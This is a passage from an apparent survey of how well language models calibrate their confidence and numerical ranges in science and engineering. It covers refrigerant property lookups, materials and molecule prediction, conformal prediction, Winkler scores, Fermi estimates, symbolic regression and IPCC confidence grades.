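Ten of the component problems involve the refrigerant R-134a. The models scored 44% to 63% on these, compared with 75% to 98% on the component problems about water. Düzkar attributes the gap to training text with many steam tables and few refrigerant tables, but inferred this from the scores without examining the training data.

If the inference is right, a property can be well established in science but appear rarely in training text. R-134a has been a standard refrigerant for decades, and CoolProp computes its properties from an accurate published equation. An engineer who knows that any refrigeration handbook has the data has no obvious reason to trust a model less on R-134a than on steam.

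Besides scarce text, the type of component could also explain the poor results on R-134a. Most of the R-134a problems concern compressors, the component on which the models did worst. The work a compressor needs is the ideal work divided by the efficiency, but models often multiplied instead, which is correct for a turbine. At an efficiency of 82%, the figure in one of the problems, this mistake gives 67% of the right answer.

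The zero point of enthalpy is also a convention. ThermoQA sets the enthalpy of liquid R-134a at 0°C to 200 kJ/kg and states this in each question, but models tended to use other conventions. Many American textbooks give the same liquid an enthalpy of about 52 kJ/kg, so every value from their tables would be about 148 kJ/kg too low. The grader would mark these values wrong, although the differences between them, which determine the work, would be right.

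### Adding a confidence test

A researcher could turn ThermoQA into a calibration test by asking the model for the probability that each of its numbers lies within 2% of the reference value. The researcher would have to drop the ±0.5 allowance. The refrigerant questions should be plain lookups, so that compressor formulas don't affect the result, and should ask for differences in enthalpy, which don't depend on the convention. The researcher would then calculate overconfidence separately for ordinary steam, supercritical water and R-134a.

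The existing scores suggest how large the effect might be. If each model's confidence equalled its overall lookup accuracy and stayed the same for supercritical water, GPT-5.4 would be overconfident there by about 8 percentage points (97.8% confidence against 89.5% accuracy) and MiniMax by about 40 (85.2% against 45.0%). Some of that overconfidence could come from difficulty alone (the hard-easy effect), so the test would also need equally hard lookups about ordinary steam.

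Ten questions are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model gets 9 out of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 60% to 98%. Three runs don't solve the problem, because they repeat the same ten questions. Asking for five properties of each state doesn't solve it either, because formulas connect the properties. For example, enthalpy is internal energy plus pressure times specific volume, so an error in internal energy tends to produce an error in enthalpy.

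With 90 of 100 answers correct, the interval narrows to 83–94%. With 250 questions, the standard error at GPT-5.4's level of accuracy would be about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect overconfidence of 8 points. CoolProp can compute as many answers as needed, so the main cost would be running the models.

### When the model can call property software

In a preliminary trial, Düzkar let the models call CoolProp. Lookup scores rose to nearly 100% for every model, while scores on full cycles hardly changed. Düzkar gives no detailed figures, but the trial suggests that software removes recall errors but not errors of method, such as a wrong formula or a skipped step. A model's confidence in its final answer should then depend mostly on whether it set up the calculation correctly.

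Software can also reject requests outside the range of its data, a check that a language model answering from memory lacks. For example, the standard formulation for water and steam, which CoolProp uses here, covers pressures up to 100 MPa at temperatures up to 800°C.

Access to tools can also raise or lower a model's stated confidence, depending on the tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a prompt to use them, and after training to use them. They compared only questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions, so that changes in accuracy would not affect the results. On one set of factual questions, web search raised mean confidence in these wrong answers from 87.9% without tools to 90.1% with the prompt and 94.8% after training. On a set of mathematics problems, a code interpreter lowered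 it from 97.1% to 91.3% with the prompt and 89.0% after training.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy but raise a model's confidence, while running code gives definite feedback. Property software is like the code interpreter in that it returns the same result every time. But 89% confidence in wrong answers is still severe overconfidence, and the experiment tested only one small model and no property software.

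### Language models as predictors

Software cannot look up the properties of a new molecule or crystal that nobody has measured, so a model has to predict them. Researchers have tested stated confidence, output consistency and token probability on such predictions.

In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested the confidence that seven language models stated in their predictions. In each prompt, they listed between 30 and about 1,000 molecules with their measured values, then asked the model to predict the value for one more molecule and give a standard deviation for the prediction. The models showed no sign of having memorised three of the four datasets, but six of the seven showed signs of having memorised the fourth, a well-known set of solubilities called ESOL.

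On the three clean datasets, a larger stated standard deviation only weakly predicted a larger error. The rank correlation between the two was mostly 0.2 to 0.4 and never above 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Conventional statistical models trained on the same molecules did about as well.

The language models tended to state wider uncertainty for molecules that were less similar to the examples in the prompt. With 30 examples, the median correlation between similarity and the stated standard deviation was −0.56. The correlation between similarity and actual error was much weaker, at −0.21. The test molecules were a random sample from the same collections as the examples, so the test shows little about entirely new kinds of molecule.

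The ESOL results show how recall affects calibration. Busch and colleagues asked the models for the published solubilities without examples. They counted a molecule as recalled if at least one model reproduced its value to three significant figures. They divided each prediction error by the stated standard deviation and took the root mean square. A result of 1 means the stated uncertainty was about the right size, and a higher result means overconfidence.

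| Predictor | All 150 molecules | 63 recalled | 50 never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.76 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| TabPFN (not a language model) | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.36 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was very underconfident about the recalled values and overconfident about the others, where its errors were 27% larger than its stated uncertainty implied. When all the molecules are pooled, it therefore looks only slightly underconfident. GPT-6 Astra's stated uncertainty matched the size of its errors for the molecules that no model recalled, so overconfidence on unfamiliar values is not inevitable.

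Recall does not explain the whole difference between the two groups. TabPFN, a statistical model with no access to published solubilities, also did worse on the never-recalled molecules, so they must be harder to predict. But TabPFN's ratio rose by half between the groups, while Sonnet's tripled.

Consistent answers can be a misleading sign of accuracy when language models predict numerical properties. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 25 language models on materials questions, running each question ten times. In two of the tasks, the models predicted numbers from a chemical formula, including the band gap, the energy an electron needs before a material can conduct. Models without extra training gave much the same number each time, but it was often far from the reference value. The root-mean-square error in the band gap was 1.3 electronvolts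 (eV) for GPT-4.1 and 2.2 eV for Llama 2 13B, on a scale from 0 to 8 eV.

The researchers used a setting that makes a model's output less random, which explains some of the agreement between runs. With the same setting, answers to classification questions, such as the type of a crystal's lattice, still varied widely when accuracy was low. Variation between runs was therefore a useful warning of low accuracy for classification questions, but not for numerical ones.

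Busch and colleagues compared how well the spread of three repeated predictions and the stated standard deviation ranked the errors. The spread did better in only 8 of 126 comparisons on the clean datasets, but in 24 of 42 on ESOL. Agreement between runs seems to be a better sign that a model is recalling a published value than that a new prediction is accurate.

Ozawa, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Scale-Dependent Input Representation and Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Materials Property Prediction*, used two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, to predict band gaps and formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements). Before extra training, the probability the models assigned to the tokens of a predicted number had no clear relation to its error. After training on about 125,000 crystals, predictions with higher token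 probability tended to be more accurate, and discarding the low-probability ones reduced the average error.

The relation held for the digits before the decimal point. When Ozawa and colleagues included the later digits, the predictions with the highest probability were not the most accurate. They tested the method on about 10,000 crystals from the same database and did not hold out any chemical family, so its value for unfamiliar materials is unknown.

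### Holding out a chemical family

Researchers imitate a new kind of material by training a predictor without one chemical family and then testing it on that family. The results show that predicting the properties of a missing family does not always require extrapolation. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 such tests, mostly with specialised predictors. In one series, they removed every compound of a chosen element from the training data and then predicted those compounds' formation energies.

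ALIGNN is a graph neural network that represents a crystal as atoms joined by links. In 85% of the element tests, its predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in formation energy. Most of the held-out compounds lay in regions the training data covered well, because chemically similar elements remained in the data. The model clearly failed on some elements, including hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, whose chemistry differs too much from that of other elements.

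LLM-Prop, a language model trained to predict properties from written descriptions of crystals, did well when the test crystals were a random sample. But it was the worst of the predictors in most of the tests on crystals containing an element left out of training. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the other predictors describe each element by attributes such as its group in the periodic table, whereas a language model receives a symbol and may not learn which elements are similar.

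General-purpose language models have also done poorly at direct prediction. *MOTIF* (Jang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used 753 layered perovskites, crystals in which organic molecules separate the inorganic layers. It divided the compounds into six families by organic molecule and held out each family in turn. A conventional statistical predictor had a mean error of 0.122 eV in the band gap, compared with 0.461 eV for the best method that asked a language model for the number. Band gaps in this dataset have a standard deviation of 0.39 eV, so answering with the average, 2.41 eV, every time would have given a smaller error.

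The language model may even have had an advantage, since its original training text could have included papers on any of the six families. It was more useful for sorting the organic molecules into groups by properties such as size and flexibility. With those groups, the statistical predictor's error fell to 0.111 eV. Neither Li and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues measured the language models' confidence.

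Specialised predictors can learn to estimate their own uncertainty during training. In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 12 graph neural networks to do this and tested them on 1,375 held-out groups of materials. Each network predicted a distribution instead of a single value, and the researchers ran it 50 times with random parts switched off. An uncertainty measure that combined both techniques correlated most strongly with the actual errors in most tests. This is evidence that the measure usefully ranks predictions by their likely error, but not that it is calibrated. The result also doesn't carry over to a chatbot's stated confidence, which doesn't come from training on measured errors in materials.

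### Detecting unfamiliar materials

Another approach leaves the predictor unchanged and adds a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. An engineer could then ignore the flagged predictions or check them by experiment. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on 264 usable combinations of four types of graph neural network, five properties and 15 ways of holding out a group, such as all nitrides or all cubic crystals. Each detector scored how unusual a material looked in the network's internal representation. AUROC here is the chance that a held-out material scored higher than a familiar one.

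The best detector had a mean AUROC of 0.531, barely above chance. To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on materials already labelled as familiar or held out. For refractive index and shear modulus, the classifier reached a mean AUROC of about 0.60, so the networks still contained some information that the detectors did not pick up. For the other three properties, it stayed at about 0.50. While learning to predict those properties, the networks had apparently lost the information that distinguished the two groups, so a better detector would not recover it.

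In 111 of the 264 combinations, however, the network's error was no larger on the held-out materials than on familiar ones, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that many such tests require only interpolation. In the rest, detectors based on distance or density worked better the more the error grew.

For an engineer, the more practical test is whether a detector removes the worst predictions. Yu and colleagues compared each detector with random removal and with a perfect detector, which discards the predictions with the largest errors first. On average, the detectors achieved between 14% and 37% of the perfect detector's improvement over random removal. The detectors also need access to the network's internal representation, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

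## Numerical ranges, within and beyond the data

Many engineering questions have numerical answers, such as the strength of a steel or, in ThermoQA, the enthalpy of steam. A model can answer these with a range and the probability that the range contains the true value.

### Coverage and the Winkler score

For N questions with true values yᵢ and stated ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the share of ranges that contain the truth is

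Coverage = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the true value lies in the range and 0 if it doesn't. Statisticians call the stated probability the nominal level. If a model's nominal 90% ranges cover 70% of the true values, the ranges are too narrow and the model is overconfident by 20 points.

High coverage is easy to achieve. A model that put the tensile strength of every steel between 0 and 1,000,000 megapascals (MPa) would have 100% coverage, but its ranges would be useless. It could even reach exactly 90% by giving that range for nine steels in ten and a range that is sure to be wrong for the tenth.

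The Winkler interval score, which dates from 1972, penalizes both width and misses. For a range with nominal level 1 − α,

Score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

where d is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the range, or 0 if the range contains it. Lower is better. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so each unit of d costs as much as 20 units of width. Suppose a model gives a nominal 90% range of 480 to 520 MPa for a steel whose strength turns out to be 530 MPa. The score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. A range of 450 to 550 MPa would have scored 100. If the strength had been 500 MPa, the narrow range would have won by 40 to 100.

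Like the Brier score, the Winkler score is a proper scoring rule, because the factor 2/α makes it best to report the range one believes. For a 90% range, this factor is 20. Raising the upper end by 1 MPa always adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 whenever the true value lies well above the range. The change is worthwhile as long as the chance of a value above the range is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

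When quantities differ enormously in size, researchers compute the score on logarithms, because the largest quantities would otherwise dominate the average. On a logarithmic scale, a range from 10 to 20 is as wide as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of 1,000 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. Fermi questions call for a rough estimate based on general knowledge and simple reasoning, and every answer in this set is a whole power of ten. One question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (10¹³), and another the force in newtons on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour (10³). The researchers used 500 questions to fit their calibration corrections and the other 500 for testing.

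The study used three inexpensive commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. The prompt allowed brief reasoning and then required two whole numbers, L and U, defining a range from 10^L to 10^U. It asked for a confidence level of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. A model could give the same number for both L and U if it was nearly sure of the power of ten.

On average, the nominal 99% ranges contained the true value 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

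Many of the misses were also large. At the 99% level, where a miss by one power of ten adds a penalty of 200 points, the three models' average Winkler score was 293. The average miss was therefore up to about 1.5 powers of ten across all the questions, or up to about four across the 35% of ranges that missed. A few extreme questions may account for much of that average, because the answers could range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

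To explain the plateau in coverage, Epstein and colleagues propose that models neglect the tails of their own distribution. In their "perception tunnel" theory, a model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution for the answer, but in any one reply the model uses only a continuous slice of it. The slice contains a share β of the total probability and falls in a random place each time. The model then states a range as if the slice were the whole distribution, so the range contains only

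β × (1 − α)

of the full distribution. If β is 0.65, nominal ranges of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% would cover 58.5%, 61.8%, 64.4% and 64.9%. Coverage could never exceed 65%, whatever level the user requested.

This roughly fits the results, but so would a simpler explanation, that the models mostly ignored the percentage in the prompt. The theory also assumes that the full distribution is accurate. If the theory holds, a user could correct the ranges by asking the same question many times and, for a 90% range, taking the 5th percentile of all the lower ends and the 95th percentile of all the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that under their assumptions these percentiles converge to the correct ends of the range for any β, but they report no experiment with the method.

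One repair they did test was to ask GPT-4o-mini for a single whole number instead of a range and read the token probabilities of the alternatives. Starting with the most probable number, they added others until the total probability passed the target. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. The Winkler score improved at 95% and 99% but got worse at 90%, where the added penalty for wider ranges exceeded the reduction in penalties for misses. The other two models' interfaces did not expose enough token probabilities for this method.

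### Ranges from newer models

Newer models still state ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities in later news reports, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply, and let them search older articles. The best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose nominal 90% ranges contained 79.1% of the answers. GPT-5.4's ranges contained 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5%. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained more than 80%, but for answers above 100,000, most contained less than 65%. All the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, but not wide enough.

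Hobor, Brcic and colleagues found even lower coverage in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026). They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from raw survey data, so most would not appear in any publication. The models' nominal 95% ranges covered between 9% and 44% of the true values, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. An estimate on FermiEval needs only the right power of ten, which may explain why much weaker models had higher coverage there.

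More reasoning does not reliably improve coverage. Hobor and colleagues found no significant effect of reasoning effort on coverage when they pooled the models. Qin and Andriushchenko found that Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% between low and high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed at about 77%. Stating the confidence level in the prompt helped more consistently. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68% when the prompt named no level, 7 points lower than when it asked for 90%.

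Models can still be overconfident when they have data to analyse. In *CausalDS* (2026), models used datasets to estimate the effect of one variable on another. Every model's nominal 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's contained it 46% of the time.

A badly calibrated range can still contain information. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had six models state full probability distributions for unknown quantities and found these distributions about as informative as five samples of real data. Such a distribution is much more useful to an engineer with no measurements than to one with fifty.

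### Conformal prediction from nine past errors

Conformal prediction sets the width of a range from errors the model has already made. It works with any model, because it uses only the model's predictions and the true values, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe. For an 80% range and nine past errors, it works as follows:

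1. Collect nine questions that played no part in training the model and whose answers are now known. Record the size of the error on each. Suppose the errors in predicted steel strength, in order, are 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 31 and 58 MPa.
2. Find the required rank by multiplying the number of errors plus one by the nominal level, and rounding up. Here that is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the error with that rank. The eighth smallest is 31 MPa.
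4. Add and subtract it from each new prediction. If the model predicts 640 MPa for the next steel, the range is 609 to 671 MPa.

The "plus one" counts the new steel's own error, which is still unknown. If the new steel comes from the same population as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The range misses only if the new error is the largest or second largest, which has a 20% chance of happening. The seventh smallest error, 22 MPa, would have covered 78% of the past steels but would cover only 70% of new ones.

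The guarantee holds regardless of how the errors are distributed or how good the model is. A poor model gets wide ranges. But the 80% is an average over all the sets of nine errors the researcher might have collected. Coverage over many new steels varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. With 500 past errors, the standard deviation would be about 2 points.

Nine errors are also too few to support a very high level of confidence. A 90% range uses the largest of them, 58 MPa. A 95% range would need the tenth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so only an infinitely wide range carries the guarantee. A finite 99% range needs at least 99 past errors. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this limit as a form of extrapolation, since the user wants to know about errors larger than any in the sample.

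The same procedure can correct ranges that a model states itself. Epstein and colleagues measured how far each true value lay outside the stated range, counting the distance as negative if the value lay inside. For a 99% range, they took the 496th smallest of the 500 results and extended both ends of every new range by that amount. Coverage came close to the nominal level for all three models. The average Winkler score at 99% fell from 293 to 119, so the gain in coverage outweighed the loss in precision.

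This correction adds the same number of powers of ten to every range, even where the model's confidence was justified. Hobor and colleagues instead divided each error by the width of the model's stated range, then scaled new ranges by a factor derived from these ratios. Wider ranges, which indicate more doubt, therefore grew more. Coverage approached 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. Both teams drew their test and correction questions from the same collections, which is the situation the guarantee covers.

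### When the new questions are unlike the old ones

The argument about ten equally likely places fails if the new steel belongs to a family on which the model does worse. If the model's errors on that family are three times as large, nine typical errors would be 12, 21, 27, 36, 45, 54, 66, 93 and 174 MPa, and only three of these are within 31 MPa. The nominal 80% range would then cover about a third of new steels from that family, and the calculation would not show the shortfall.

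In *SteelAgent*, Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026) report this loss of coverage for real steels. In their system, a language model chooses the calculations and explains the results, but a conventional statistical model predicts the strength and conformal prediction sets the range. For one common alloy steel, the system predicts 1,746 MPa, with a nominal 90% range of 1,546 to 1,945 MPa. The table shows how nominal 90% ranges performed as the test steels became less like those in the data.

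| Test steels | Coverage (%) | Mean width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0 | 378 |
| Grades left out of the data | 83.1 | 357 |
| Whole families left out | 76.1 | 385 |
| Whole sources of measurements left out | 37.6 | 412 |

From the top row to the bottom, the ranges grew by only 9% while coverage fell by 53 points, so a user can't tell from a range's width which row applies. The test doesn't identify why the ranges failed on new sources, because the mix of steels changes along with the laboratory or database that supplied them.

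Unfamiliar inputs don't always reduce coverage. Volkov and colleagues point out that if a predictor were wrong by exactly one unit everywhere, a range of plus or minus one unit would contain the true value for any input. Coverage depends on whether the errors grow, and nobody can check that without measurements from the new conditions.

Engineering data suggest that numerical ranges often miss the true value beyond the data they were built from. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 statistical methods on seven datasets. The hardest tests included concrete older than any tested specimen, a power plant on days hotter than any in its record, and a jet engine with a new kind of fault. Under familiar conditions, nominal 95% conformal ranges covered at least 94.6% of the points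 in every dataset. In the hardest tests, the mean coverage of the 11 methods that always gave a range was between 40% and 75%, and no method was consistently better than the rest. Methods based on decision trees failed because a tree gives the same output for every input beyond the last value in its data, so its range stops changing however far the conditions move.

Weighted conformal prediction, the twelfth method, gives more weight to past errors from conditions that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced it for cases where old and new conditions overlap. In that paper's test on aerofoil noise data, a moderate shift in conditions lowered the coverage of ordinary 90% ranges from 90.2% to 82.2%. Beyond the recorded data, there are few or no similar errors to weight, so the method returns an infinite range, which is equivalent to giving no answer.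 This happened 98% of the time on the five datasets where Lawal and colleagues tested pure extrapolation. On the few concrete specimens for which the method gave a finite range, coverage was only 67%.

A method that declines almost every extrapolated question cannot show how uncertainty grows from just outside the data to far beyond it, though an engineer may prefer no answer to a range wrongly labeled as having 95% confidence.

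### Language models as curve fitters

A user can also give a language model a few measurements and ask the model itself to predict the value at an unmeasured point, for example to decide which experiment to run next. *Elicitation Matters* (2026), by Lei and Cooper, studies this use with as few as two data points. With so little data, many curves fit equally well, and a model should be less certain where those curves differ more.

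A model may hit the right curve by luck when many others were possible, so comparing confidence with error isn't enough to test this. Lei and Cooper therefore measure how much the curve could vary given the data. They generate many curves from one family, such as bell curves with different heights, widths and centres, and discard those that don't pass close to the measured points. The reference ambiguity v(x) is the variance among the remaining curves at position x. It is almost zero near a measured point, because all the remaining curves pass close to it. Elsewhere the curves can spread apart. For example, if two points on a bell curve are known, the peak may lie between them or off to one side.

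The researchers then compare the ambiguity with the model's own uncertainty u(x), which they take either from token probabilities or from the variance among repeated answers. Their measure is the rank correlation between the two over a grid of positions:

A = ρ( u(x₁), …, u(xₘ) ; v(x₁), …, v(xₘ) )

A value of 1 means that the model was least certain exactly where the data left the most possibilities open. Like AUROC, the measure depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so a model could score 1 with uncertainties ten times too small. The score also varies with the family of curves the researchers start from. The measure can therefore supplement coverage but not replace it.

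With a neutral prompt, the correlation was often weak or negative. Lei and Cooper added a warning that the description was "underdetermined" and that many curves of the stated family could still fit. This warning improved the correlation when the model answered for one position at a time. Predictions spread out where the data were ambiguous and mostly remained compatible with the stated family. An irrelevant warning about colour and smell in descriptions of food had little effect, so the improvement came from the content of the first warning. The size of the improvement varied between models.

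The effect was much weaker when the model answered for all positions in one list than when it got a separate prompt for each position, with the same measurements each time. Each number in a list depends on the ones already written, so an early mistake can carry through the rest. The lists produced smoother curves, but these agreed less well with the measurements and the stated family. Token probabilities could also be high within each list even when the lists differed from one run to the next. A smooth table of ten extrapolated values is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, and separate questions give a better picture of the uncertainty.

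Even the point-by-point answers reflected unstated assumptions about the curve. GPT-4o's bell curves rarely rose above 1, and it often placed the two measurements on opposite sides of the peak, although the data didn't require it. Naming the correct curve family in the prompt improved the predictions, and naming a wrong one made them worse.

The model could extrapolate far beyond its data when it was told the correct family of functions. It was given two points between −5 and 5 and asked for values at x between 10 and 10,000. It correctly predicted almost zero for bell curves and roughly continued the trend for straight lines. The examples were few and free of noise, but they suggest that extrapolating far from the data is less difficult when the form of the equation is known.

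Familiarity also helped in a test of optimization. Lei and Cooper tested GPT-4o on the Branin function, a standard test surface whose best points are well known, without naming it. On the standard version, GPT-4o's predictions led to good points faster than those of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits curves and estimates its own uncertainty. The advantage disappeared when Lei and Cooper moved the best points, so the model's knowledge of the usual surface had apparently helped only while the problem resembled it.

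More data didn't always make the models more confident. In 300 runs, the researchers revealed 20 measurements one at a time. In the runs without contradictory points, each new measurement could only rule out curves, yet the model's confidence typically fell before it recovered. The timing of this drop and recovery depended on the order of the measurements, whereas a Gaussian process with fixed settings ends in the same state for any order. All these experiments asked for numerical answers without written reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length first.

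### Rival equations

Lei and Cooper usually chose the family of curves in advance, but in research the form of the equation is often the main unknown. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the formulas 1 + 0.1x and e^(0.1x) never differ by more than 0.5%, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. At x = 30, the first gives 4 and the second about 20. A researcher who keeps only the better-fitting formula won't see how far the two predictions diverge outside the data.

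Symbolic regression is the search for an equation that fits a set of data. In *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, Cham, Tama and Wang (2026) use a language model to propose equations and keep the competing ones to measure uncertainty. On one problem about population growth, two of the leading equations gave almost the same values within the range of the data but very different values just beyond it, in a region that extended the range by a quarter.

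A small language model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, proposes eight forms of equation at a time, leaving the constants blank. Conventional software fits the constants to 3,200 data points and scores each equation, with a penalty for extra constants. The method keeps the 24 best equations. The top equation's score is usually so much better than the others that the prediction comes almost entirely from that equation. To measure disagreement among the equations, Cham and colleagues make the weights more even, so that about eight equations contribute substantially. They calculate the spread σ(x) of the equations' predictions around the main prediction at each x.

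Conformal prediction turns this spread into a range. On 800 further data points, the method divides each error by the spread at that point. For a 90% range it takes the 721st smallest result, q, and the range for a new point is

prediction ± q × σ(x)

The range is narrow where the rival equations agree and wide where they diverge. The 800 points all lie within the original range of the data. Cham and colleagues also set aside points just beyond that range, but without their true values, since a researcher who is extrapolating wouldn't have any, so these points can't be used to calibrate the ranges. One version of the system used them only to show a second language model, acting as a critic, where the equations diverged, and the critic's advice did not improve coverage. The conformal guarantee therefore applies only within the data, and coverage outside has to be tested.

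The test used 109 problems in chemistry, population biology, the stretching of materials and oscillation. Each problem had 500 points beyond the range of the data. The comparison method put a conformal range of constant width around the same predictions. The figures below are for the best version of the system, which had no critic.

| Nominal 90% ranges | Constant width | Width from rival equations |
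|---|---|---|
| Coverage within the data (%) | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Coverage beyond the data (%) | 62.7 | 96.4 |
| Problems with at least 88% coverage beyond the data | 58 of 109 | 100 of 109 |

Both methods looked equally good within the data, so a test limited to familiar conditions would have given no reason to prefer either. Beyond the data, the constant range was too narrow on nearly half the problems. The new ranges were slightly too cautious on average, but they were not wider everywhere, since the two methods had about the same typical width on the problems where both reached 88%. The new ranges also had a lower median Winkler score, 0.0028 against 0.0057, though chance could explain that difference.

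The ranges worked even though the system seldom found the true equation. Its top-ranked equation matched the true one on only 12 of the 104 problems where Cham and colleagues could check. Keeping several equations wasn't enough on its own. With an earlier search method, LLM-SR, averaging 24 equations but keeping the range's width constant gave 63.5% coverage beyond the data, compared with 62.7% for a single equation. Using the equations' disagreement to set the width raised coverage to 92.8%. In a trial on the development problems, weighted conformal prediction lowered coverage from 61% to about 40%.

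The method depends on having rival equations that disagree where their predictions may be wrong. With Ensemble-SINDy, which combines terms from a fixed list and uses no language model, coverage beyond the data rose from 36.5% to only 76.2%. The test problems were also synthetic, with one formula governing both the data and the region beyond it. Real systems can change behaviour outside the tested range, as pipe flow does when it stops being turbulent. Equations fitted only to turbulent flow might agree closely at a Reynolds number of 1,000 and all be wrong, which would make the range too narrow.

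## Climate findings graded by expert confidence

Measuring accuracy or coverage requires a known true value. Some scientific findings don't have one yet, so researchers can only compare a model's rating with how sure the experts are. The largest source of such expert ratings is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, whose reports grade thousands of findings.

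### The panel's two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the grading rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rates the agreement as low, medium or high. The team uses both ratings to grade its confidence as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no fixed rule converts the ratings into a grade, so two teams may grade the same combination differently.

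The likelihood scale expresses the probability of an outcome. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%. Authors use the scale when they can quantify the uncertainty, and they should normally have high or very high confidence in the finding.

A confidence level is not a probability, and the guidance warns authors against reading it as one. "High confidence" doesn't mean that a fixed share of such findings will prove correct, so ECE and the Brier score can't be applied to these levels. A single finding can use both the confidence and likelihood scales. The panel's 2021 report gives a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end.

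### The dataset and the task

*ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) contains 8,094 sentences from the three main IPCC reports of 2021 and 2022, which cover physical science, impacts and mitigation. It includes only complete sentences that end with a confidence grade in brackets, so it lacks many of the best-established findings, which IPCC authors may state as fact without a grade. It also leaves out the grade "very low confidence", which hardly occurs in the final reports.

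The test set has 300 statements: 50 graded low confidence, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. The researchers showed the model each statement without its grade, told it that climate scientists had graded the statement on evidence and agreement, and asked for the grade. The model therefore had to estimate the experts' confidence rather than report its own. It could also reply "I don't know". Random guessing would score 25%, but a fairer baseline is the 33.3% that always answering "high" would score.

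For example, the panel has low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones. The dataset might include the statement "The frequency of tropical cyclones has changed over the past century", with "low" as the correct answer. A model that answers "medium" overstates the panel's confidence by one grade, and one that answers "very high" overstates it by three. A port engineer who trusted the second model might design for a trend that scientists can't yet establish from the records.

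No model can underrate this low-confidence statement, because "low" is the lowest option. A model could underrate a medium-confidence finding, such as that more than three million years have passed since the Earth was last 2.5°C warmer than in 1850–1900. A reader who took this finding as low confidence would give the evidence less weight than the experts do.

A low confidence grade doesn't mean that a statement is probably false. If the statement that cyclone frequency has changed gets a low grade, the evidence that it has stayed the same may be just as weak. A model that answered that there had been no change would be overconfident, and a test that only collects one-word grades wouldn't detect the mistake.

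### The first results

GPT-4, the best model in June 2023, graded 44.3% of the statements correctly, or 47.0% when the prompt included four graded examples. Three college-educated volunteers without climate expertise averaged 36.2%. The table shows the mean rating that two models, both given the four examples, assigned to statements at each expert grade, with low counted as 0 and very high as 3.

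| Experts' grade | GPT-4 | Command-XL | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Very high (3) | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.88 |

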